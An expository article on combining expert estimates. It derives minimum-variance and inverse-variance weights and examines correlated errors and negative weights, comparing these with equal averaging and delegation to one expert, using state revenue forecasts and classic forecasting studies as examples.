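# Minimum-variance weighting of expert estimates compared with delegation to one representative

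## Expert error and the three ways to reach one estimate

People who estimate the same quantity rarely agree, so a group that has to act on one number needs a rule for choosing it. The group can take the plain average, weight the estimates so that more reliable members count for more, or delegate by using one member's estimate for the whole group. Statisticians, management scholars and philosophers have studied which rule produces the most accurate estimate, under names such as forecast combination and opinion aggregation.

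Michigan faces this choice each January and May, when the House Fiscal Agency, the Senate Fiscal Agency and the state's Department of Treasury forecast tax revenue separately and then meet to agree on one figure for the budget. On 15 May 2026, their fiscal year 2027 forecasts for the General Fund, the state's main unrestricted fund, were some $270 million apart. The slides of the Consensus Revenue Estimating Conference's *Economic and Revenue Forecasts* (2026) list the Senate agency's forecast as $14,103.5 million, the Treasury's as $14,164.0 million and the House agency's as $14,374.0 million. The three agreed on $14.17 billion, according to the Michigan Department of Treasury's *Administration, Fiscal Agencies Reach Consensus on Revenue Estimates* (2026). The plain average would have been about $44 million higher. The agreed figure is very close to the Treasury's, but the other two may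 not have deferred to the Treasury, because its forecast was in the middle and compromises tend to end up there.

IPPSR, a policy research institute at Michigan State University, found that the House agency's May forecasts of the General Fund missed by an average of 3.9% for fiscal years 2005 to 2015, compared with 7.4% for the Senate agency and 7.9% for the Treasury. IPPSR's updated comparison, *How Accurate Are Michigan Revenue Estimates Now?*, written around the end of 2020, gives average errors of 3.4% for the Treasury, 4.2% for the House agency and 4.5% for the Senate agency. A legislator who had proposed in 2016 to let the House agency forecast alone would have picked the agency with the best record at the time, but the Treasury later became more accurate.

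The comparison here is about accuracy, but a group may also want other things from its rule, such as fairness. Martini and Sprenger (2015), in *Opinion Aggregation and Individual Expertise*, distinguish how well a procedure tracks the truth from whether members can accept it as fair. They point out that letting one person decide usually fails on fairness but may be acceptable on accuracy if that person is by far the most competent.

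### Bias, noise and mean squared error

An expert's estimate error is the estimate minus the true value. The error in Michigan's forecast for fiscal year 2027 is not yet known, because the year ends on 30 September 2027. Kansas forecasters also prepare independent estimates and then agree on one, and their error for fiscal year 2025 is known. The Kansas Division of the Budget's *State General Fund Revenue Estimate for FY 2026 and FY 2027* (2026) lists an original estimate for that year of $9,546.4 million, adjusted for new legislation, and actual receipts of $10,022.0 million. The error was therefore −$475.6 million, which means the estimate was about 5% too low.

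One error is weak evidence of a forecaster's accuracy, because the forecaster may have been lucky or unlucky, so it is better to look at errors over many comparable questions. Suppose an expert's error is +5 on half the questions and −1 on the other half. The average error, +2, is the expert's bias. Subtracting the bias from each error leaves the noise, which is +3 or −3. The error variance is the average of the squared noise, here 9. Its square root, the standard deviation, is 3, which is the typical size of the noise in the original units.

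Mean squared error is always the error variance plus the squared bias. For errors of +5 and −1, it is (25 + 1)/2 = 13, which is the variance of 9 plus the squared bias of 4. In general, if b is the bias and e the noise, the squared error is b² + 2be + e², and the middle term averages to zero because the noise does.

Bias and noise require different remedies. A group can subtract a member's bias if it knows how large the bias is, but it can't subtract noise in advance. Averaging several people's estimates reduces the noise, but if they all tend to guess two units too high, the average will also tend to be two units too high.

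Bias and noise are harder to tell apart in a real record than their definitions suggest. According to IPPSR's *Michigan Sees Advantage from Consensus Revenue Projections*, the House agency's forecasts were 3.9% too low on average, while their average miss regardless of direction was 5.1%. Most of the misses therefore went the same way, which looks like bias. But the record is short, with four fewer estimates from the House agency than from the other two, and a single year can shift the average in a short record. The agreed forecasts were about 3% below actual revenue on average, and roughly half of that gap came from fiscal year 2011, when revenue beat the forecast by 17%.

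Choosing squared error is also a judgment about how bad different errors are. It makes one miss of 10 as bad as a hundred misses of 1, and it treats overestimates and underestimates alike. A state treasurer might weigh them differently, since overestimating revenue can lead to a deficit, while underestimating it leaves money unspent. In *When Is a Crowd Wise?*, Davis-Stober, Budescu and colleagues (2014) use squared error because it lets them derive results without assuming a particular error distribution. They warn that another measure, such as average absolute error, can change the conclusions.

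The last quantity, error correlation, measures how far two experts tend to err in the same direction on the same question, on a scale from −1 to 1. Suppose two unbiased experts each miss by +3 or −3, so that each has an error variance of 9. If their errors are unrelated, the correlation is 0. They then miss on opposite sides half the time, which makes the average of their estimates exactly right in those cases, and the error variance of the average is 4.5. If they miss on the same side three times out of four, the correlation is 0.5 and the variance of the average rises to 6.75. At a correlation of 1 they always miss on the same side and the average is no more accurate than either estimate alone, while at −1 their errors always cancel.

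Michigan's three agencies are unlikely to be near zero on this scale. They all draw on national and state data about output, unemployment, and home and car sales, so a shock tends to throw all their estimates off in the same direction. The COVID-19 pandemic, for example, left the state with far less revenue in fiscal year 2020 than the agencies had forecast in their joint estimate.

### Every rule as a set of weights

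Plain averaging, weighting by reliability and delegation look like different procedures, but one formula covers them all. If n experts give the estimates x₁, x₂, …, xₙ, the group's estimate is

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ, with w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ = 1.

Forecasters call this the linear opinion pool. As *Regularized Ensemble Forecasting for Learning Weights from Historical and Current Forecasts* (2026) notes, it is the most common way to combine forecasts of a continuous quantity, and the simple mean is its natural benchmark. Equal weighting sets every weight to 1/n. Delegation gives one person a weight of 1 and everyone else 0, which is how *Optimizing Forecast Combination Weights Using Exponentially Weighted Hit and Win Rate Losses* (2025) describes the common practice of picking the best forecaster. Weighting by reliability falls between equal weighting and delegation.

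The weights have to add up to one for a simple reason. If every expert says 100, the group should say 100 too. It also follows that the group's error is the same weighted sum of the individual errors, because the true value drops out of the calculation. For unbiased experts with independent errors, the mean squared error of the group's estimate then takes a very short form, which Klein and Sprenger, in *Modeling individual expertise in group judgments* (2013), take as their starting point:

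w₁²v₁ + w₂²v₂ + … + wₙ²vₙ,

where v₁ is the first expert's error variance, and so on. Most of the benefit of averaging comes from those squares. An expert with a weight of one half passes on only a quarter of his or her error variance to the group. With biased experts, the square of the weighted sum of their biases comes on top. With correlated errors, each pair of experts adds a further term: twice the product of their two weights, their two standard deviations and their correlation.

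Delegation gives one person all the weight, and the plain average gives everyone equal weight. A group that knew every variance, bias and correlation, and was free to choose any weights, could therefore always do at least as well as with either method, since both are among its options.

The median also fits the formula. Ge, Böttcher and colleagues (2024), in *A knapsack for collective decision-making*, write it as a weighted sum by putting the estimates in order and giving the middle one a weight of 1. For Michigan's General Fund, taking the median would have meant using the Treasury's forecast for 2027 and the House agency's for 2026. An odd-sized group that uses the median therefore adopts one member's estimate, as it would under delegation, but that member is whoever gave the middle estimate, so nobody has to judge who is more reliable.

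### A fixed representative, a specialist or a random pick

A group can let one person decide in at least two ways. With a fixed representative, the group uses the same person's estimate for every question, so that person always has weight 1 and everyone else has weight 0. With case-by-case delegation, the group sends each question to the expert it thinks best on that question, so the person with weight 1 can change from one question to the next.

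Csaszar and Eggers, in *Organizational Decision Making* (2013), distinguished the two in a model of how firms judge opportunities, and compared both with voting and averaging. Böttcher and Klingebiel, in *Organizational Selection of Innovation* (2024), applied the distinction to choosing among many projects. They place projects and experts on a line that represents fields of knowledge, and the standard deviation of an expert's noise equals his or her distance from the project. If three experts are at 2, 5 and 8 and a project is at 9, a fixed representative at 5 judges it with a standard deviation of 4, and so an error variance of 16, while the expert at 8 has an error variance of 1. The representative would make no error on a project at 5.

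The fixed representative in this model is a generalist whose position in the middle keeps the total distance to all projects small. Ge and colleagues note that this person may not be especially qualified on any given project. Case-by-case delegation performs better in theory, but it requires the group to know who is best on each question, not only who is best overall.

A group can also draw its representative by lot. Theorists use this as a benchmark because it represents delegation by a group that doesn't know who is reliable. *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (2021) treats it as a simple strategy that more elaborate ways of combining forecasts should improve on. Davis-Stober and colleagues call a crowd wise if its weighted average has an expected squared error no larger than that of a member drawn at random. They allow unequal chances, so the draw can favour more skilled members.

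If a group picks one expert by lottery, it takes on that expert's whole error, whereas averaging the estimates allows errors to offset each other. Suppose two experts are off by +4 and −2. A coin toss between them gives an expected squared error of (16 + 4)/2 = 10. Their average is off by +1, for a squared error of 1. The difference of 9 is the mean squared distance of the two estimates from their average. The same identity holds for any group and any question, as long as each expert's weight in the average equals their chance of being picked in the lottery. Whenever the experts disagree, the average therefore has a lower expected squared error than the lottery, even if the experts are biased or their errors are correlated.

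The average of a group's guesses can be much more accurate than the guess of a randomly chosen member. Duke Fuqua's *Are Crowds Wiser Than Individuals?* reports an example from Jack Soll, a professor at the school, in which a randomly chosen person's guess of a dollar amount was $45 off on average and the average of all the guesses was $1 off. Beating a random member doesn't require much accuracy, though. Davis-Stober and colleagues reanalysed a sports betting experiment in which participants made systematically biased predictions, and found that the crowd beat its individual members in every condition without being particularly accurate.

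### Three experts with error variances of 1, 4 and 9

Three hypothetical experts, A, B and C, illustrate the comparison. Their estimates are unbiased and their errors are independent. A has an error variance of 1, B of 4 and C of 9, so their estimates typically miss by about 1, 2 and 3 units. Because the estimates are unbiased, each expert's mean squared error equals their error variance.

| Rule | Weights on A, B and C | Mean squared error |
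|---|---|---|
| A as fixed representative | 1, 0, 0 | 1 |
| B as fixed representative | 0, 1, 0 | 4 |
| C as fixed representative | 0, 0, 1 | 9 |
| Equal weighting | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 14/9, about 1.56 |
| Representative picked at random | all the weight on one, each with a chance of 1/3 | 14/3, about 4.67 in expectation |

The plain average gives each estimate a weight of one third, so each variance is multiplied by one ninth and the expected error is (1 + 4 + 9)/9. A random pick selects each expert with probability one third, so its expected error is (1 + 4 + 9)/3, three times as large. For n unbiased experts with independent errors, the random representative's expected error is always n times that of the plain average, whatever the variances.

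Equal weighting has a larger error than A alone because it gives C's much noisier estimates the same weight as A's, but its error is still far smaller than that of B or C alone. A suitable set of unequal weights does better than A alone, bringing the error below 1. Case-by-case delegation is no better than always choosing A as long as A is the most precise on every question. It would help if C, say, were very precise on some questions and poor on the rest.

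These figures all assume that the group knows the error values of 1, 4 and 9, which real groups seldom do. Equal weighting does not require them. Delegation requires knowing only which expert is best, though choosing the wrong one can raise the error from 1 to 9. Weighting by reliability requires the most information. *Downside-Controlled Online Forecast Combination under Delayed and Revised Outcomes* (2026) explains that weights estimated from a limited record of past errors are uncertain, and that this uncertainty adds to the variance of the combined forecast, often by enough to make it worse than the plain average.

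## How minimum-variance weights are calculated

Suppose a group relies entirely on expert A, whose error variance is 1, and then moves 1% of the weight to C, whose error variance is 9. If their errors are independent, the combined estimate has an error variance of 0.99² × 1 + 0.01² × 9, or 0.981. The variance falls because each expert's error variance is multiplied by the square of their weight, so A's contribution shrinks by almost 2% while C adds only 0.0009. The group therefore gains by giving even its worst expert a little weight. Moving more weight to C lowers the variance further, up to a point. At the minimum-variance weights, no shift of weight between any two experts lowers the error variance.

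### Independent experts

For unbiased experts with independent errors, the group wants the weights that make

w₁²v₁ + w₂²v₂ + … + wₙ²vₙ

as small as possible, where v₁ is the first expert's error variance and so on. The weights must still add up to one, since otherwise the group could reach zero by setting every weight to zero. The usual tool for minimising something under such a condition is a Lagrange multiplier, an unknown number λ that multiplies the condition and brings it into the expression:

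L = w₁²v₁ + … + wₙ²vₙ − λ(w₁ + … + wₙ − 1).

Setting the derivative with respect to each weight to zero gives 2wᵢvᵢ = λ, or wᵢ = λ/(2vᵢ). Since λ is the same for everyone, each weight is proportional to one over that expert's error variance. Dividing by the total makes the weights add up to one:

wᵢ = (1/vᵢ) / (1/v₁ + 1/v₂ + … + 1/vₙ).

These are the inverse-variance weights. The group's error variance rises at a rate of 2wᵢvᵢ as expert i's weight grows, and at the best weights this rate is the same for every expert. When A has all the weight, the rate is 2 for A and 0 for C, which is why moving 1% of the weight from A to C lowered the variance.

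Statisticians call 1/vᵢ the precision of expert i. If P is the sum of all the precisions, then with inverse-variance weights each term wᵢ²vᵢ equals (1/vᵢ)/P². The terms add up to P/P², or 1/P, which is the error variance of the combined estimate.

A, B and C have precisions of 1, 0.25 and about 0.111, which add up to 1.361. Their weights are therefore 0.735, 0.184 and 0.082. The combined error variance is 1/1.361, or 0.735, which equals A's weight because each expert's weight is the combined variance divided by that expert's own variance, and A's variance is 1. With A and B alone, the combined variance would be 0.8, so including C lowers it by about 8%, even though C's typical error is three times A's. Adding an unbiased, independent expert always lowers the combined variance, however imprecise the expert is, because it increases the sum of the precisions.

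An expert whose typical miss is twice as large as another's gets a quarter of the other's weight. Only the ratios between the variances matter, so the weights would be the same if the variances were 10, 40 and 90. A group that knows only the relative accuracy of its members can therefore still calculate the right weights, but it can't calculate how accurate the result will be.

The derivation assumes that the experts are unbiased or that the group has already subtracted their bias. A small remaining bias in a low-weight expert adds little error. If C's estimates ran two units too high, the group's estimate would be 0.16 too high, which would add less than 0.03 to its mean squared error. The same bias in A would add more than 2 to the mean squared error.

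### Correlated errors and the covariance matrix

When errors are correlated, the calculation also needs the error covariance of each pair of experts, which is their correlation times their two standard deviations. The covariance matrix, written Σ, is a square table of these numbers, with the experts' own error variances on the diagonal. If w is the column of weights and ι a column of ones, the error variance of the combined estimate is w′Σw, where the prime turns a column into a row. The Lagrange step now gives 2Σw = λι. Solving for w and scaling the weights to add up to one gives the general formula, which Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues, in *The forecast combination puzzle*, state together with the error variance it achieves:

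w = Σ⁻¹ι / (ι′Σ⁻¹ι), with error variance 1/(ι′Σ⁻¹ι).

In practice this means solving as many linear equations as there are experts. Suppose A's and B's errors have a correlation of 0.25, so that their covariance is 0.25 × 1 × 2 = 0.5, while C's errors are unrelated to either. The equations are

x_A + 0.5x_B = 1,
0.5x_A + 4x_B = 1,
9x_C = 1.

The solutions are 0.933, 0.133 and 0.111. Dividing each by their sum, 1.178, gives weights of 0.79, 0.11 and 0.09, and one over the sum gives an error variance of 0.85. B had more than twice C's weight when the errors were independent, but now has only slightly more weight than C because part of what B contributes repeats A.

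Each entry of Σw is the covariance between one expert's error and the group's error. At the best weights, these covariances all equal the group's error variance, V. If one expert's error had a lower covariance with the group's than another's, the group could reduce its error variance by shifting weight from the second expert to the first.

Since the group could always delegate, its error variance at the best weights is never larger than its most precise member's. Dickinson (1975) published a proof of this in *Some Comments on the Combination of Forecasts*. Claeskens and colleagues add the exact condition for a tie. Delegating to expert j does as well as the best weights if and only if every other expert's error has a covariance with j's equal to j's own error variance. The others' errors then consist of j's error plus noise that is uncorrelated with it, so including their estimates cannot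 reduce the group's error variance below j's.

All of this holds for known variances and correlations. Once a group has to estimate them, Dickinson's guarantee no longer holds.

The mathematics is older than the literature on forecasting. Clemen's review *Combining forecasts* (1989) traces it to Laplace, who in 1818 used the joint distribution of two estimates' errors to derive a formula for combining them. Laplace concluded that the formula was of no practical use while that distribution was unknown. Max Halperin's 1961 article *Almost Linearly Optimum Combination of Unbiased Estimates* gave a minimum-squared-error combination. Forecasters in the early 1970s seem to have been unaware of this earlier statistical research.

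### The same weights from Bayes' rule

Minimising a variance is one way to arrive at these weights. Winkler (1981), in *Combining Probability Distributions from Dependent Information Sources*, took a Bayesian route, in which the decision maker treats the experts' estimates as data about an unknown quantity. Suppose the decision maker starts with no view of the quantity and believes that the errors follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with a known covariance matrix. For every possible true value x, the decision maker can work out what errors the experts would have made and how probable those errors are. With independent errors, that probability is highest where the sum

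(x₁ − x)²/v₁ + (x₂ − x)²/v₂ + … + (xₙ − x)²/vₙ

is smallest. Setting its derivative to zero gives the inverse-variance weighted average. With correlated errors, the same steps lead to the formula with Σ.

The Bayesian version yields a probability distribution for the unknown quantity. If A says 100, B says 104 and C says 97, the distribution centres on 100.5 and has a standard deviation of 0.86, so the true value lies between about 98.8 and 102.2 with 95% probability. A decision maker who has a prior view can include it as an estimate from one more expert, with its own precision. The Bayesian version assumes normal errors, which the minimum-variance derivation doesn't require.

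Somewhat oddly, the width of this distribution depends only on the variances and correlations that the decision maker assumed, not on how much the experts actually disagree. It would be just as narrow if A had said 100 and B 130. A sensible decision maker would take such a gap as a sign that the assumed variances are wrong, but the basic model doesn't allow for that possibility. Winkler also found that the combined distribution is quite sensitive to how dependent the sources are, and the case of two experts shows why.

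### Two experts with correlated errors

Forecasters usually date their field from Bates and Granger's *The Combination of Forecasts* (1969), which used two sets of forecasts of airline passenger traffic. George Barnard had already averaged the same two sets in 1963 (Clements 2017). Bates and Granger's contribution was to let the weights differ and ask which weights were best.

Let the two experts have standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂ and an error correlation of r, and give the first a weight of w and the second 1 − w. The error variance of the combination is

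V = w²σ₁² + (1 − w)²σ₂² + 2w(1 − w)rσ₁σ₂.

Its derivative with respect to w has to be zero:

2wσ₁² − 2(1 − w)σ₂² + 2(1 − 2w)rσ₁σ₂ = 0.

Collecting the terms that contain w gives

w(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂) = σ₂² − rσ₁σ₂,

and so

w = (σ₂² − rσ₁σ₂) / (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂).

The denominator is the variance of the difference between the two errors. The lecture notes *Combination of Forecasts* use this to check that the solution is a minimum. The second derivative of V is twice that variance, which is positive unless the two errors always differ by the same amount. The notes also state that equally precise experts get a weight of one half each, whatever the correlation between their errors.

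The airline data include two sets of monthly forecasts for 1953. One came from exponential smoothing, which extrapolates from past values and gives recent ones more weight. The other came from a Box-Jenkins model, a more elaborate statistical description of how a series depends on its own past. Liu and Vasnev (2026) reprint the errors in *Corrected Forecast Combinations*. The mean squared errors, which Bates and Granger labelled variances, were 196 for exponential smoothing, 188 for Box-Jenkins and 150 for the combination, which was the plain average of the two forecasts.

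The weights that would have worked best can be calculated from the twelve pairs of errors in the table. If the forecasts are treated as unbiased, the errors have a correlation of about 0.56, and the formula gives exponential smoothing a weight of 0.47 and Box-Jenkins 0.53. These weights would have lowered the mean squared error only from 150.0 with equal weights to 149.9, even though they are fitted to the same months they are tested on. Almost all of the gain in this example, the most famous one of combining forecasts, therefore comes from averaging rather than from the choice of weights.

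In the same table, Liu and Vasnev found a larger improvement from correcting the average forecast each month by half of the previous month's error, which reduced the mean squared error from 150 to 103. The average tended to miss in the same direction as in the month before. Minimum-variance weights don't use such patterns over time.

Weights matter more when the experts differ more in precision. The following table assumes one expert has a standard deviation of 1 and the other has a standard deviation of 2. The last column shows the error variance if the group ignores the correlation and uses the inverse-variance weights, 0.8 and 0.2, in every row.

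| Error correlation | Weight on the better expert | Weight on the other expert | Error variance with the best weights | Error variance with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.71 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.25 | 0.875 | 0.125 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1.12 |
| 0.8 | 1.33 | −0.33 | 0.80 | 1.31 |
| 1 | 2 | −1 | 0 | 1.44 |

At a correlation of 0.5, the numerator is 4 − 0.5 × 1 × 2 = 3 and the denominator is 1 + 4 − 2 × 0.5 × 1 × 2 = 3, so the better expert gets all the weight and delegation to that expert is optimal. A group that ignored the correlation and used weights of 0.8 and 0.2 would have an error variance of 1.12, compared with 1 if it had delegated.

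Claeskens and colleagues give an upper limit on how much ignoring correlations can increase the error variance. For two experts with correlation r, the variance is at most 1/(1 − r²) times what it would be with the best weights, so at r = 0.5 it is at most a third higher. The actual increase here is 12%.

### Zero and negative weights

The less precise expert gets no weight when the correlation r equals σ₁/σ₂, the ratio of the smaller standard deviation to the larger, because the numerator of that expert's weight, σ₁² − rσ₁σ₂, is then zero. With standard deviations of 1 and 2, the ratio is 0.5. At that correlation, the second expert's error behaves like the first expert's error plus unrelated noise with a variance of 3, so the second estimate adds nothing to the first.

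Both experts get positive weights if the correlation between their errors is below the ratio of the smaller standard deviation to the larger. If the correlation is above that ratio, the less precise expert gets a negative weight. If the group rules out negative weights, it does best by delegating to the more precise expert whenever the correlation is at or above the ratio. Under the same restriction, a larger group does best by delegating to a fixed representative if the representative's correlation with each other member is at least the ratio of the representative's standard deviation to that member's. Delegation can therefore be optimal among well-informed people who share most of their information, provided one of them is clearly more precise. If two experts are equally precise, the ratio is 1, and delegating to either is worse than averaging unless their errors are identical.

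A more precise expert doesn't always get a larger weight. If A and B have a correlation of 0.5 and C is independent of both, the weights on A, B and C are 0.9, 0 and 0.1. B is the second most precise expert but gets no weight, while C, the least precise, gets some because C's errors are independent of A's.

Suppose the correlation is 0.8, the better expert estimates 100 and the other estimates 106. Because the second expert's weight is negative, the combined estimate is 1.33 × 100 − 0.33 × 106 = 98, below both estimates. In *Too similar to combine?*, Radchenko, Vasnev and Wang (2023) explain the logic. The two experts usually miss on the same side, and the less precise one usually misses by more. If that expert's estimate is the higher of the two, both are probably too high, so the group should start from the better estimate and move away from the worse one, here by a third of the gap. At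 a correlation of 1, the second expert's error is exactly twice the first's. The gap of 6 then equals the better expert's error, and subtracting it from 100 gives the true value, 94. This correction is also why the error variance in the table falls again once the correlation passes 0.5.

Negative weights can arise even among equally precise experts whose errors are only weakly related. Radchenko and colleagues work out when this happens to one forecaster who shares some error with several others who are unrelated to one another. If there are four others, all five forecasters are equally precise, and the first has a correlation of 0.3 with each of the others, the formula gives the first a weight of about −0.08 and each of the others 0.27. A blend of the others' errors accounts for a little over a third of the variance in the first forecaster's error, so subtracting a small fraction of the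 first forecaster's estimate cancels some of the error in theirs.

The logic of negative weights is sound, but they have a poor reputation among forecasters, and Bates and Granger themselves argued that they are anomalous, according to Clemen. One reason is that people find the results hard to accept. Michigan legislators might well balk at a revenue figure below the forecasts of all three agencies. The more serious reason is that the results can be absurd. In *Combining Economic Forecasts*, Clemen and Winkler (1986) combined forecasts of growth in US gross national product from four leading econometric models between 1971 and 1982. For one quarter, the models forecast 8.5%, 7.4%, 3.3% and 7.6%, and actual growth was 6.8%. The covariance formula produced weights from −2.36 to 3.36 and a combined forecast of −9.0%. In another case, forecasts between 8.9% and 12.5% produced a combined forecast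 of −5.2%, when actual growth was 13.1%.

These were extreme cases, and Clemen and Winkler had calculated their weights from only five past quarters, which is very little data for estimating four variances and six correlations. But the conditions that produce negative weights were present throughout their data. They calculated 48 correlations, one for each pair of models at each of four horizons for both nominal and real growth, and all were between 0.82 and 0.96. For example, the errors of Chase Econometrics and Data Resources in forecasting nominal growth two quarters ahead had a correlation of 0.92, and Data Resources' typical miss was about 0.83 times as large as Chase's. In a combination of the two, Chase would have had a weight of roughly −0.5.

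High correlation also makes the weights very sensitive to small mistakes. Winkler and Clemen (1992), in *Sensitivity of Weights in Combining Forecasts*, identify this instability as an important reason why such weights often perform poorly in practice. For example, if two experts' errors have standard deviations of 1 and 1.05 and a correlation of 0.98, the weights are 1.65 and −0.65. If the group misjudges which expert is slightly more precise, it will reverse them. The correct weights reduce the error variance by 2%, from the better expert's 1 to 0.98, while the reversed weights increase it by 22%, to 1.22. An ordinary track record is too short to establish a 5% difference in typical error.

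Most forecasters therefore set negative weights to zero, or ignore the correlations so that negative weights never arise. In Clemen and Winkler's data, ignoring the correlations worked better. Keeping the combined forecast within the range of the individual ones reduced the mean squared error of the covariance method by 6.9% on average, while treating the errors as independent reduced it by 17.4%, even though they were clearly far from independent. Radchenko and colleagues agree that cutting off negative weights usually helps, because it stabilises the weights, but in their simulations zero was rarely the best cut-off. When they used the data to choose the cut-off for the European Central Bank's survey of professional forecasters, the combined forecasts beat the plain average by more than 10% for inflation and more than 20% for unemployment in the best cases. Some of the information in negative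 weights may therefore be worth keeping if a group has a long enough record.

### How many independent experts a group is worth

Correlation also limits how much a group can gain by adding members. Suppose n experts all have the same error variance v, and every pair has the same correlation r. Nothing distinguishes the experts, so the best weights are equal. The combined error variance then has n terms of v/n² from the individual variances and n(n − 1) terms of rv/n² from the pairs, which add up to

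v(1 + (n − 1)r)/n.

A group of m independent experts with the same variance would have an error variance of v/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the number of independent experts to which the group is equivalent:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

If r is positive, m approaches 1/r as n grows and never exceeds it. This is because each expert's error can be split into a part that everyone shares, with variance rv, and a personal part, with variance (1 − r)v. Averaging shrinks the personal part towards zero but leaves the shared part unchanged.

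| Error correlation | 2 experts | 5 experts | 10 experts | 100 experts | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.82 | 3.57 | 5.26 | 9.17 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.67 | 1.82 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.05 | 1.09 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.11 |

Two experts with uncorrelated errors provide more information than a hundred whose errors have a correlation of 0.5. Clemen and Winkler (1985) introduced the idea of counting equivalent independent experts in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* and called the upper bounds "remarkably low". They also found that the value of consulting one more source can fall quickly when sources are dependent.

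The airline forecasts fit the formula well. With a correlation of 0.56, two forecasts are worth 1.28 independent ones, and dividing their average mean squared error of 192 by 1.28 gives the 150 in Bates and Granger's table. The four econometric models had correlations between 0.82 and 0.96, so if they had been equally precise, together they would have been worth only between 1.03 and 1.16 independent models. Clemen and John Guerard later applied the 1985 method to forecasts of gross national product and concluded that obtaining more than one econometric forecast wasn't worthwhile.

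A group can therefore improve its estimates more by reducing the correlation between its members' errors than by recruiting new members. *Methods for Combining Experts' Probability Assessments* recommends training experts so that their opinions are relatively independent. Ten experts with a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to 1.82 independent ones. Adding ninety more with the same correlation raises this to 1.98, while halving the correlation among the original ten raises it to 3.08.

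## When error levels are known: weighting, averaging and the best expert

A group that knows every error variance and correlation can't do worse with the minimum-variance weights than by delegating or averaging equally, because both are among the weightings it chooses from. This also holds for biased experts if the group minimises mean squared error instead of variance. It still holds if the group rules out negative weights, since neither delegation nor equal averaging uses them.

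The guarantee applies only to the best possible weights. *To combine or not to combine* used the 3,003 data series of the M3-Competition, a forecasting contest, and found that the best individual forecasts, chosen with hindsight, were on average as accurate as the best combinations. This is consistent with the guarantee, because the combinations in a study need not include the best possible weights, but it suggests that the gain over a forecaster who really is the best may be small.

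### What the best expert gains from the others

For independent experts, one over the combined error variance is the sum of the individual precisions. If v₁ is the best expert's error variance and V is the variance with the best weights, then

v₁/V = 1 + v₁/v₂ + v₁/v₃ + … + v₁/vₙ.

For A, B and C, whose error variances are 1, 4 and 9, delegating to A gives an error variance 36% higher than minimum-variance weighting does, because 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 is about 1.36. The difference in standard deviation is smaller, with weighting reducing it from 1 to 0.86.

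The gain shrinks quickly as one expert becomes more accurate than the others, because each term falls with the square of the ratio between their typical errors. The table shows this for two independent experts. Delegating to the better one gives an error variance of 1 in every row.

| Typical miss of the other expert | Error variance with the best weights | Error variance with equal weights |
|---|---|---|
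| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1.5 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 2.50 |
| 5 | 0.96 | 6.50 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 25.25 |

The lecture notes *Combination of Forecasts* point out that the best weight on the first of two forecasters approaches one as the second gets worse, so weighting gradually turns into delegation. Less precise experts can still be valuable if there are enough of them. Nine independent experts whose typical error is three times the best expert's are together worth a second expert as good as the best one. If their typical error is ten times as large, it takes a hundred of them.

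Correlation usually reduces the gain further. If the second expert's standard deviation is k times the first's and their error correlation is r, the ratio for two experts becomes

v₁/V = 1 + (1/k − r)²/(1 − r²).

Suppose the standard deviation of the second expert's errors is k = 1.2 times that of the first's. The first expert's error variance is then 1.69 times that of the minimum-variance weighted average if the two experts' errors are independent, 1.15 times if their correlation r is 0.5, and only 1.003 times if it is 0.8. Once r exceeds 1/k, about 0.83, the gain from weighting grows again, but only if the second expert gets a negative weight.

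An expert who knows that he or she is the best might still wonder how much weight to give everyone else. Pilgrim and Becker (2024), in *Individuals, Crowds, and the Network Dynamics of Belief Accuracy*, treat the rest of the group as a single independent adviser. An expert who keeps a weight of w and gives the group 1 − w becomes more accurate if

v_expert > v_group × (1 − w)/(1 + w).

The right-hand side approaches zero as w approaches one, so a small enough weight on the group always helps, however good the expert is. Rearranging the condition shows that the expert gains from any weight on the group between zero and twice the best weight. For instance, A's best weight on B is 0.2, so A gains from any positive weight below 0.4. The plain average gives B a weight of 0.5, and A would do better alone.

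Pilgrim and Becker also reanalysed six published experiments in which people made an estimate, saw or discussed other people's estimates and then revised their own. Even the most accurate participants were more likely to improve than to get worse. To avoid counting lucky guesses as skill, Pilgrim and Becker measured each person's accuracy on questions other than the one being analysed. But they sorted people only roughly into quarters, so the result is little evidence of what happens to someone far more accurate than the rest.

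### When the plain average beats the best expert

Equal weighting has no guarantee against delegation. Let the better of two unbiased experts have a standard deviation of 1 and the other a standard deviation of k. The error variance of their plain average is (1 + k² + 2rk)/4. The average beats the better expert if this is below 1, which means

k² + 2rk − 3 < 0, or k < −r + √(r² + 3).

When the two experts' errors are independent, the simple average is more accurate than the better expert as long as the other expert's error standard deviation is less than 1.73 times the better one's, or equivalently, its variance is less than three times as large. The limit on the ratio of standard deviations falls to 1.30 at a correlation of 0.5 and to 1 at a correlation of 1, where the average can never be more accurate than the better expert.

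A larger group gives the average a better chance. Suppose one expert has a standard deviation of 1, the other n − 1 all have a standard deviation of k, and every pair has the same correlation r. The plain average then beats the best expert if

(1 + (n − 2)r)k² + 2rk < n + 1.

For independent experts, this simplifies to k < √(n + 1). The table gives the largest k at which the average does as well as the best expert.

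| Error correlation | 2 experts | 3 experts | 10 experts | Very large group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.73 | 2.00 | 3.32 | no limit |
| 0.25 | 1.50 | 1.60 | 1.83 | 2.00 |
| 0.5 | 1.30 | 1.33 | 1.39 | 1.41 |
| 0.8 | 1.11 | 1.11 | 1.12 | 1.12 |

At a correlation of 0.8, extra members hardly help. If the best expert's typical error is more than about 11% or 12% smaller than everyone else's, delegation beats the plain average in a group of any size.

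Chase's and Data Resources' forecasts of nominal growth had an error correlation of 0.92. At that correlation, an equal-weight average of two unbiased forecasts is more accurate than the better one alone only if the worse one's typical miss is less than 1.04 times the better one's. Chase's typical miss was about 1.2 times Data Resources', so if both models were unbiased, averaging them would have produced an error variance about 17% higher than using Data Resources alone.

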